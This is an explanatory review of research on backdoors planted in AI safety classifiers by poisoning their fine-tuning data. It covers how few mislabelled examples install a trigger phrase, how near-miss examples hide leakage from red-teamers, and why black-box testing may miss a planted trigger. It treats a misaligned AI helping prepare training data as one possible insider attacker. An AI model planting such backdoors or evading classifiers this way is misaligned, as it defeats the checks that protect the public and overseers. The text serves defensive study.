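# Poisoned Fine-Tuning Backdoors in Safety Classifiers and the Limits of Black-Box Red-Teaming

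## Safety classifiers, backdoors and black-box red-teaming

A safety classifier is a model that labels an AI system's input or output text as harmful or harmless, so that the system can block harmful text. AI companies add these classifiers to large language models (programs like Anthropic's Claude that answer requests in ordinary language) because users keep finding ways around the models' own training to refuse harmful requests. The concern is greatest for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

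A classifier learns from labelled examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change what it learns. Someone with that access might teach it to let through any harmful request that contains a secret phrase, while it works normally on all other requests. Companies judge these classifiers mainly by red-teaming, in which they invite people to attack them. People attacking from outside might well never find such an exception.

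### How a constitutional classifier is made

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the method Anthropic uses. It starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. In their chemical-weapons example, explaining high-school chemistry is on the harmless list, and acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful one. Adding training examples drawn from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier needs both sides of a boundary to learn where it lies.

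To turn the rules into data, the team has a language model with no training to refuse write requests and answers for each category, and a filter removes any refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. The team also adds ordinary harmless text. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a similar pipeline, in which a language model extracts single rules from the constitution and writes dangerous and harmless queries for each, varying the speaker's expertise, the tone and the kind of information wanted. Some of the harmless queries are full of pathogen names and laboratory terms, so that the classifier does not learn to treat jargon as a sign of bad intent. In both pipelines the label follows from the rule behind the example, so nobody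 has to judge the examples one at a time. This makes the method attractive, but it is also part of the problem described below.

The next step is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing language model on this smaller dataset for the single task of telling harmful content from harmless content. A constitutional classifier is therefore a safety classifier trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules.

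The classifier gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x when the score reaches a threshold τ. A lower τ catches more harmful inputs but also blocks more harmless ones, so developers usually fix the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags, and set τ to match. Bowers and colleagues allowed a rate of 1% on about 5,000 harmless biology-related queries. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated most of their classifiers to 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

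The strictness of a classifier's settings matters a great deal when interpreting its test results. The prototype that Anthropic's first red-teamers tested was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and still stopped over 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

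In the first generation, one classifier screened the user's input and a second scored the answer one word fragment at a time, cutting it off once the score passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with "exchange" classifiers that assess the answer together with the request. In their final system, a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5.

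### What the red-teamers saw and what they found

A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for nearly all harmful questions in a field. Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because someone building a weapon needs many answers and lacks the knowledge to check them.

Anthropic ran the first campaign through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated over two months. They sent text to the guarded model through Anthropic's programming interface or web console and got back an answer or a block. In some respects they knew more than a real attacker would. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, gave them the ten CBRN questions they had to get answered and, for most of the programme,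 told them which of their answers had counted and let them try again. Sharma and colleagues mention no access to the classifiers' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to the training data. This is black-box red-teaming, in which people or programs test a model adversarially by sending it inputs and can examine only its outputs. White-box access includes the weights and internal activations.

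The test covered the whole guarded system, so attacks were judged by the answers they extracted. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average of the model without safeguards, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it reached that score on all ten questions. The bounty was up to $15,000.

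None of the 113 reports succeeded. Nine got answers to more than six questions when Sharma and colleagues required half the detail an unguarded model would give. When they required the full detail, no report got more than five, and the most successful tester got six across all their reports. Many of the best-scoring answers also owed their scores to weaknesses in the grading and would have been of little use. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate whose mean was 4,720. Sharma and colleagues calibrated the estimate on the testers' own reports of their time, which people may well overstate.

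That result is for the prototype. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, describes a public test of a more practical version. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get through eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Then four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. An automatic grader gave participants quick feedback, which a real attacker lacks, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the week, which it would not do in real use. Still, the public found a universal jailbreak in less than a week.

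Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack the successor for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. Testers again worked through the programming interface and had eight target queries. Anthropic now also gave them sample questions with their grading lists, because it had found that this improved the submissions. The maximum bounty had risen to $35,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. After 30 hours of work, one tester found what the paper calls a high-risk vulnerability, an attack that gets more than five of the eight questions answered at half detail.

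The paper's preferred measure is the number of such vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. The rate was 0.005 for the new system, based on one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and 0.019 for the older design, based on 13 in 695,000. The new system may well be stronger, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate its rate reliably. At the older rate, testers would be expected to find three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none by chance about one time in nine, even if the attempts were independent, which they were not. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and the bounty rules between the campaigns.

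A footnote in the same paper deserves more attention than the rates because it shows that a failure to find a jailbreak depends on who looked, with what tools and for how long. The bounty programme had also produced no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, a cascade of two classifiers without the probe. Expert testers working outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This limit applies even to ordinary weaknesses, which skilled people know how to look for, and a weakness that someone has deliberately planted and tried to hide is a harder case.

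### Backdoors, and what else can let a harmful request through

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a secret phrase or feature. The idea dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs if they carried a particular sticker (*BadNets*). Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* showed that a small number of altered training examples could plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

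A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has altered. For a safety classifier, it is a harmful request that carries the trigger and has the label "harmless". Fine-tuning pushes the classifier towards whatever labels it gets. All the other harmful examples push the score up, and the poisoned ones push it down. What the poisoned ones have in common, and the rest lack, is the trigger, so the trigger is what the classifier learns to respond to. Two rates describe the outcome:

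- The backdoor success rate is the share of harmful inputs carrying the trigger that the classifier fails to flag.
- The attack success rate is the share of harmful inputs without the trigger that it fails to flag. Lower means more robust.

Both rates are based only on the classifier's label. Sharma and colleagues also use the term "attack success rate", but they count harmful answers from the complete system, so the two kinds of figures are not directly comparable.

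A backdoor is one of several things that can let a harmful request through. An ordinary jailbreak exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Gu and colleagues drew this distinction early on, when they described adversarial inputs, images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, as "bugs in non-malicious models". Anyone can discover an unplanned weakness, and different people tend to discover the same ones, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be any string its author likes. Prompt injection, a jailbreak that places text inside an input to give the model reading it new instructions, comes close to a backdoor in form. Because a constitutional classifier is itself a language model, such text can be aimed at the classifier as well as at the model behind it. Bowers and colleagues call prompt injections the kind of jailbreak closest to the trigger they used.

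Honest labelling errors are harder to distinguish from poison, at least one example at a time. Synthetic data contain many doubtful labels. Sharma and colleagues dropped one source of training data from their improved classifiers because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy. A mislabelled harmful request looks much the same whether a program produced the label by mistake or a malicious employee added it. The difference shows across the whole dataset, because accidental errors don't share a secret phrase that someone could use to bypass the classifier, though they may make it less accurate in general or on some topic.

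The code around the classifier can also contain a backdoor. An insider could write an exception into it so that the system never flags a request containing a fixed string, even though the classifier itself is sound. This code can also fail by accident. In the first campaign, one report seemed to have answered all ten questions, until Anthropic found that a programming mistake had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. Citing the company's own risk report, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the relevant classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Cunningham and colleagues include reliable infrastructure in their security requirements because of this kind of risk. Finding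 such faults requires checks on software and configuration, and the faults are little evidence of whether anyone has interfered with what the classifier learned.

### Who would plant a backdoor

Bowers and colleagues consider an attacker inside the company who can edit the fine-tuning dataset and wants to be able to get past the classifier once it is in use. The attacker may be a human employee or a misaligned AI that helps prepare the data. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

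An attacker could add a backdoor with a line of code, but Bowers and colleagues suggest that poisoning the training data may be easier to hide, because wrong labels are subtle and a company may have no standard procedure for reviewing training data. This is plausible, but it depends on how companies work, which the study did not test. The argument would be much weaker for a company that reviewed changes to its data as strictly as changes to its code.

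The attacker has to keep the number of poisoned examples small, because developers may read a random sample. If k of N examples are poisoned, the probability that a random sample of r examples contains none of them is about (1 − k/N)^r. With a few dozen poisoned examples among 33,000, roughly the size of the study's largest training set, a reviewer who reads a hundred examples will miss them all about nine times in ten. Bowers and colleagues left more thorough defences, such as an automated check of every example, to later work. They also did not address poisoning of the far larger body of text used to pretrain the underlying language model.

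The classifier must also pass the company's tests, or the backdoor will be useless. Poisoned examples contradict the rest of the training data, so learning from them may make the classifier more lenient towards inputs that resemble the trigger, or more lenient in general. Leakage here means such unintended effects on inputs without the exact trigger. It might give the attacker away, because red-teamers would find the classifier oddly easy to beat or the developers would see its scores fall on their standard attack sets. An attacker who foresees this can add near-miss examples, which are harmful training examples that contain an altered version of the trigger and are correctly labelled "harmful". Bowers and colleagues call these "almost-backdoors". They are meant to teach the classifier to respond only to the exact phrase.

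An attacker who backdoors the classifier still has to get past the system's other layers. The guarded model may refuse the request, but that is a modest obstacle judging by Anthropic's own figures, in which 86% of a set of advanced jailbreaks succeeded against the model with no classifiers around it. The other classifiers are a more serious obstacle. In the 2026 system, the fine-tuned classifier contributes 45% of the final score and the probe 55%. Bowers and colleagues tested poisoning only on single classifiers, so it is unknown how well a backdoor would work in the combined system. That may depend on whether the attacker can reach the data for both parts.

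### Robustness and integrity

The word "secure" tends to cover two properties of a classifier, robustness and integrity. Robustness is how well the classifier flags disguised harmful inputs that do not carry the trigger. Integrity means that the classifier does what its developers trained it to do and contains nothing that someone else planted. A weak classifier trained on an unpoisoned dataset has integrity but little robustness. The attacker just described is trying to build the opposite, a classifier that withstands every tester's attacks but contains a backdoor.

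Red-teaming measures robustness. In principle it could also expose a failure of integrity, such as a phrase that switches the classifier off for any request, but only if a tester typed that phrase. Such a find would earn the highest marks under Anthropic's rules, because the phrase would provide much of what a universal jailbreak needs.

Gu and colleagues described the same difficulty in 2017 for a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The customer accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches a*. A dishonest supplier wants the model to reach a* on ordinary images and to give the wrong answer on images with the trigger, and the customer's test does nothing to prevent the second. Anthropic's testers are much harder to get past than a fixed set of images. They adapt and follow up anything that looks promising, and some leakage might be enough to make them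 suspicious. Whether passing a red-teaming campaign is real evidence of integrity or almost none depends first on how much poison the attacker needs, because a backdoor that took thousands of altered examples would be hard to hide.

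## How many poisoned examples install a backdoor

Bowers and colleagues found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier, and that the number did not grow when they enlarged the training set. The figure of 32 is well supported for the classifier they tested. But they tried only a narrow range of training set sizes, and most of the evidence that the number stays constant comes from earlier work on other models.

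### The classifier experiment

The team fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters, to flag requests that could lead to biological harm. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two small matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

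The training sets had about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. Bowers and colleagues picked the largest size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) in a preliminary search for the settings that gave the most robust classifier. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to each set without removing any of the original examples. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 36 full training runs. For each run, they chose again which examples to poison and, for the two smaller sets, which training data to use.

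They then put the trigger in front of harmful requests from two test sets, one similar to the training data and one adversarial, and counted how many the classifier failed to flag. The runs without poison are the control, because the trigger closely resembles a prompt injection and might get some requests past the classifier even without poisoning.

With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor success rate was about 100% at all three training set sizes. Those examples made up 0.4% of the smallest set, 0.2% of the middle one and 0.1% of the largest. About 32 were still enough when the team put prompt injections into 1% of the harmful and 1% of the harmless training examples. Smaller numbers were less reliable. Bowers and colleagues excluded failed installations from their later comparisons, so some of the runs with 8 or 16 examples presumably failed.

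An attack that needed a fixed share of the training data could still succeed with 32 examples at all three sizes, so that result alone does not show that the required number is constant. If 30 examples were just enough for the largest set, seven or eight would be enough for the smallest, and 32 would work on all three. The evidence against a fixed share has to come from the runs with 8 and 16 examples, since a fixed share would make those small doses work much better on the smallest set. Bowers and colleagues conclude that doubling the training set does not double the number of examples needed. With three runs per setting, it is easier to rule out strict proportionality than slow growth in that number.

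Whether a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset matters to a company that plans to collect more data. If an attacker had to poison 0.4% of the examples, they would need 132 in a dataset of 33,000 and 4,000 in a dataset of a million. If the attacker needs 32 regardless of the dataset's size, collecting more data makes the poisoned examples rarer, and so harder to spot, without making them less effective.

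### Evidence from language models

Researchers used to describe poisoning mainly in percentages. For example, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite trend. Since every set had 5,000 examples, 2% always meant 100 poisoned examples, and the experiment can't show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

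Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text in proportion to each model's size, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how improbable the generated text is. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

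With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity had risen by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, its perplexity rose last and by about 240, while the rise for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. Larger models learn more from each example, as Bowen and colleagues had also found, and this may offset any dilution from the extra clean text.

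The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to the classifier case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. At all three dataset sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

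They also fitted a formula to the Llama results. For a dataset of n examples, β of them poisoned, the success rate is approximately

0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The requirement grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is negligible in practice. Over the fourfold range that Bowers and colleagues covered, the formula predicts an increase of about one example, too small to detect with a grid of 8, 16 and 32. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their data too, so the precise form deserves little weight.

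The Llama experiments are less like training a classifier than they first appear, because only the harmless data grew a hundredfold. The team always included exactly as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples, so the examples that most directly contradicted the poison did not increase with the rest. In a classifier's training set they would, because collecting more data means collecting more harmful requests labeled "harmful". Bowers and colleagues tested a much narrower range of dataset sizes, but theirs is the harder test on this point because they drew their smaller sets at random from the large one, so both kinds of clean example grew together.

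### Why clean data does not dilute the poison

At each training step, the training program calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the model's errors on a batch of examples (the gradient) and makes that change. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not directly weaken the model's response to it. Near-miss examples contain most of the trigger, which is probably why Bowers and colleagues needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 when they added an equal number of near-misses.

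Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. They base this on experiments in which they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch to German after a trigger. They varied the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared. The backdoor's success depended mostly on the total number of poisoned examples. But when they put many in one batch, the model needed more in total, as would happen if each poisoned batch counted as one step regardless of how many poisoned examples it contained.

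If this is right, it explains why the size of a classifier's training set would hardly matter. With batches of 32 examples, the size Souly and colleagues used for Llama, a set of 8,000 makes 250 batches, and 32 poisoned examples scattered at random fall into about 30 of them. A set of 33,000 makes about 1,030 batches, and the same number of poisoned examples fall into 31 or 32 of them. The classifier gets almost the same number of poisoned training steps either way. Souly and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

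Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, arrive at a similar prediction from a simple regression model. In their model, the fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c represent how strongly training pulls the model back towards the original. As n_c grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

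The same formula also implies, less obviously, that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. A model trained only on poisoned examples could link the planted behaviour to either the trigger or the kind of task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the link to the task. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". On digits they had never poisoned, the patch worked 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it worked 60.5% of the time.

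A safety classifier's training set provides this kind of contrast because it contains many correctly labeled harmful requests without the trigger. A developer who improves the dataset may therefore be helping the attacker, though nobody has shown this for a constitutional classifier. The 32-example runs could not have shown this effect because success was already near 100% at every size.

Training on clean data after the poisoned examples weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success rate in the Pythia models declined slowly over at least 1,700 more steps of pretraining on clean text. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Training directly against the planted behaviour took far fewer examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 German questions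 with English answers removed most of the effect, but a developer has to know what the attacker planted to write such examples.

A company could therefore finish training a classifier on data that no suspected insider could reach. Bowers and colleagues did not try this. They fine-tuned on a single dataset that included the attacker's examples, with no clean stage afterwards to weaken the backdoor.

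### How far "constant" reaches

The classifier study covered only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, from 8,000 to 33,000 examples. If the number of poisoned examples needed grew with the square root of dataset size, it would only double over that range, say from 16 to 32, and three runs per setting could easily miss that. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments covered a hundredfold range, where the same growth would be tenfold, and they saw no increase close to that. The expectation that 32 examples would work in a classifier dataset of a million therefore depends more on their result, obtained with chat models, than on the classifier study.

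The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the base model and learning rate, which Bowers and colleagues held fixed in these runs. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success went from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. For Anthropic's classifier, which the team trained with near-misses, the number was between 32 and 128. These differences don't undermine the claim that dataset size matters little, but they do mean that the figure of 32 can't be assumed to hold for another classifier.

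The number of poisoned examples needed may also depend on the trigger. Bowers and colleagues wrote theirs to give the classifier a natural reason not to flag a request, and they did not try a nonsense phrase. Souly and colleagues used meaningless triggers, including three invented Latin-sounding words, so such phrases can work, though they may need a different number of examples. A fixed phrase is about the easiest kind of trigger to learn. For more complex triggers, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoning can install only the kinds that a network of reasonable size could learn to recognise.

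Work from 2026 largely supports the principle that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor is installed, and shows how much the required number can vary. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to act as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. Once the system date reached 2026, the backdoored agent also uploaded the user's credentials. Across 161 runs, the team varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, whatever the amount of clean data, and installation became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data did not usefully predict installation. Here too, though, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

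Two differences may explain why the agent needed 750 poisoned examples when the classifier needed 32, but neither explanation has been tested directly. The agent had to learn a longer and stranger behaviour than giving a harmless label. Its clean conversations also had earlier dates where the poisoned ones had 2026, so each clean example contained a near match for the trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that results near the threshold depend partly on chance. Four runs with identical data counts and almost identical final training error ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Results based on three runs per setting therefore call for caution. Even if all nine of the 32-example classifier runs succeeded, the result would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. An insider, who may get only one attempt, might well add more than 32 poisoned examples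 to be safe.

Results from Clarke and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a "constant" number of poisoned examples. They trained Qwen3-8B, the same base model used in the classifier study, on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each request mentioned the name that served as the trigger. When mixed with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect, 500 had a modest effect, and 1,500 made the model answer most triggered prompts in German.

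Near that minimum, the amount of clean data did matter. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs peaked at 10% and 24%, but with 200,000 clean ones they peaked at 0% and 2%. The effect faded once a batch contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. Smaller batches did not strengthen the backdoor, even though they spread the same poison over more gradient steps, which is hard to explain if only the number of poisoned steps matters. With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the backdoor survived the addition of 400,000 clean ones.

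The classifier's 32 examples must have averaged far less than one per batch at any ordinary batch size, yet they worked, probably because each label directly shows the behavior to be learned, while a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German. Still, this difference suggests that a fixed number of poisoned examples works most reliably as clean data grows when that number is comfortably above the minimum. If an attacker uses only the minimum, extra clean data may defeat the attack.

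*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of poisoned documents can have little effect when the planted behaviour is hard and a lot of clean training follows. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text of models that they later turned into command-line agents, aiming to make the agents download and run an attacker's script. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, their four-billion-parameter agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of triggered prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times what had sufficed for gibberish, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. The result shows that a few hundred documents are not enough for every backdoor. It does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more, because the corpus size was fixed.

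The classifier backdoor is at the low end of this range because the behaviour is a single wrong label, the trigger is a fixed phrase, and the poison goes into the last stage of training. When Anthropic published the pretraining results, it argued that knowing the required count helps attackers little because their main difficulty is getting access to the data. An insider who can edit the fine-tuning set already has that access, and the low count makes discovery unlikely. If a classifier backdoor took 1,000 examples, as the agent's did, they would make up 3% of a set of 33,000, and someone reading a hundred random examples would probably find a few.

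## Whether a backdoor weakens the classifier on inputs without the trigger

A few dozen poisoned examples are easy to overlook in a training set, so a company may have to rely on noticing odd behavior in the finished classifier. Testers who do not know the trigger can only notice leakage, the backdoor's unintended effects on inputs without that exact trigger. Bowers and colleagues found leakage when harmful requests were wrapped in text that resembled the trigger. Their backdoored classifiers missed more of these requests than unpoisoned classifiers did. But two changes to the training data often removed the difference, and a careful developer might make one of them for good reasons.

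### Why backdoors leak

Poisoned examples teach a classifier to pass harmful requests that contain the trigger. The trigger in the study combined an instruction not to flag the request with a random password, so a classifier could fit the poisoned examples by responding to the instruction, the password or a mixture of the two.

A simplified score shows what follows from this. Let m be the margin by which a harmful request, sent alone, exceeds the threshold for flagging. Suppose the classifier learns to subtract a from the score when the input reads like an instruction to let the request through, and to subtract b when it contains the trigger's particular words and characters. It then flags the request if

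m − a·A − b·B ≥ 0

A and B are each 1 if the input has the corresponding feature and 0 otherwise. The backdoor works when a + b is greater than m, and the poisoned examples put no other condition on a and b.

If a and b are both 3, the trigger gets a request with a margin of 4 past the classifier. A different prompt injection that shares the trigger's manner but not its wording reduces the same margin to 1, so the classifier still flags the request. But a well-disguised request with a margin of only 2 now gets through. The decision boundary, which separates the inputs the classifier flags from those it passes, has moved for every input that reads like a prompt injection and is unchanged for all others.

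A real network has far more than two features, and their effects do not simply add up. The sketch still suggests looking for leakage in requests that are already hard to recognise and share something with the trigger.

Well before constitutional classifiers existed, researchers found that part of a trigger could set off a backdoor in a text classifier. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues backdoored BERT, an early language model often fine-tuned for classification. Their trigger was an everyday sentence about a trip to the cinema. When it was added to film reviews, the model gave them the attacker's label 96% of the time. Two fragments of the sentence worked 94% and 93% of the time, and a third worked 40% of the time. With the same fragments, an unpoisoned model made that error on 6 or 7% of reviews. Real reviews often contain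 such fragments, so ordinary users would have set off the backdoor by accident. The usual tests had missed the problem because accuracy on normal reviews was almost the same for the backdoored model (93.4%) as for the unpoisoned one (93.5%).

Yang and colleagues defined the false triggered rate as the share of inputs that wrongly receive the attacker's label after someone adds a piece of the trigger, averaged over several pieces. For sentence triggers, the rate ranged from 55% to 72% on three datasets of reviews. The rate was 88% and 99% on two datasets for detecting toxic language in posts, the task closest to a safety classifier's.

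The attacker does not fully control which part of the trigger a classifier learns. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to detect prompt injections, but trained it not to flag any that followed a citation of one internet standard. With 50 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on all 60 injections in the test set. Citations of other standards in the same series worked 96% of the time, but citations of other organisations' standards in the same format worked only 17% of the time, so the classifier had learned to respond to the name of the series. When Lelle repeated the attack on a small Llama model, the classifier instead responded to the ordinary word at the start of the trigger. Phrases starting with that word worked 90% of the time regardless of what followed, while other phrases worked 5% of the time.

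Leakage in Lelle's Qwen classifiers also grew with the amount of poison. With 20 poisoned examples, the trigger activated the backdoor 53% of the time and related citations did so 26% of the time. With 25 examples, those rates rose to 100% and 92%. Each amount was tested on only one classifier, and the poison made up about 4% of a very small training set, so the exact rates may not apply to other classifiers. The results suggest that an insider who adds extra poisoned examples to make sure the backdoor works may also make it easier to activate by accident.

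Ordinary users are less likely to activate a backdoor by accident when its trigger is long. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored agents on 5,000 general requests unrelated to the attack. One-word triggers led to false activations on about 1% of the requests, two-word triggers on 0.2 to 0.3%, and five-word triggers on 0.1%. A trigger as long and odd as the one in the classifier study would hardly ever appear in normal traffic. Red-teamers are more likely than ordinary users to hit such a trigger, since they type strange things on purpose.

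### What leaked in the constitutional classifier

Bowers and colleagues measured robustness on collections of adversarial requests, both unmodified and inside two sets of prompt injection templates. The generic templates surround the request with false context, such as a claim that it has already passed a safety check. The targeted templates are aimed at the classifier and give it a reason not to flag what follows. None of these inputs contains the trigger. They compared unpoisoned classifiers with successfully backdoored ones, using only classifiers trained on the two larger training sets because these were the most robust.

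The backdoored classifiers missed clearly more of the harmful requests than classifiers without a backdoor did when the requests were inside either kind of template. There was no clear increase for requests without a template. This fits the sketch above, in which the poison lowers the score only for inputs that share something with the trigger. It is also somewhat reassuring for an attacker, who had reason to fear that the backdoor would weaken the classifier more generally.

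The tests could have missed some general damage to the classifier. The threshold is set to match a fixed false positive rate, so if a backdoor lowered all scores by the same amount, the threshold would fall with them and the results would not change. A developer who calibrates the same way would not see the shift either. The comparison also included only six unpoisoned classifiers, so variation between runs could have hidden a small loss on the plain adversarial sets.

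It is harder to say whether red-teamers would notice the leakage. Bowers and colleagues point out that their test sets were fixed, whereas real testers adapt their attacks to the results and might find losses that a fixed set misses. A tester who got one request through with a prompt injection would try more of them, and might soon be testing the kinds of input on which the classifier is weakest.

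In another respect, the fixed sets are the more sensitive test. The researchers could compare the backdoored classifiers with unpoisoned ones trained in the same way, and saw that the backdoored ones did worse. A red-teamer has no such comparison. If injections succeed slightly more often than expected, the red-teamer would probably report that the classifier is weak against injections, which is true of many unpoisoned classifiers. Developers who run the same attacks on every new version would see the drop in robustness, but it would have several possible causes.

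Bowers and colleagues ask whether the loss would be large enough to stop a company from deploying the classifier. This standard makes sense for an attacker, who needs the classifier to be in use. But rejecting the classifier does not require detecting the attack, because a company can discard a weak classifier and train a new one on the same data without suspecting that anyone has altered it.

### Near-miss examples

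The first way to remove the leakage is to add near-misses, which are correctly labelled harmful requests with an altered trigger. Bowers and colleagues added one for every poisoned example. Near-misses contain the instruction not to flag, so a classifier that subtracts too much for the instruction alone gets them wrong. Training therefore pushes *a*, the amount subtracted for the instruction alone, towards zero, and the classifier has to rely on the exact password.

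Harmful requests without any trigger can teach a classifier only that the trigger makes a difference, not how much of it must be present. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned models, uses such requests for its backdoored safety classifier. Clarke and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in their digit experiment. The network could have learned to respond to any white patch, so they added one to half the untriggered images, in the corner opposite the trigger's position, and kept the correct labels.

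With near-misses, the attack success rate on the injection templates often fell to the level of the unpoisoned classifiers, but some backdoored classifiers remained weaker. An insider who can train and test copies of the classifier could discard the weaker ones, while one who can only edit the dataset has to accept whatever the company's training run produces.

This required 256 poisoned examples instead of 32, plus 256 near-misses. Bowers and colleagues attribute the increase to the difficulty of the boundary the classifier has to learn, and the makeup of their near-misses supports this explanation. A quarter had no password, and the rest had the right form but the wrong password. To classify these correctly, a classifier has to tell one string of random characters from another, which is much harder than noticing an unusual instruction.

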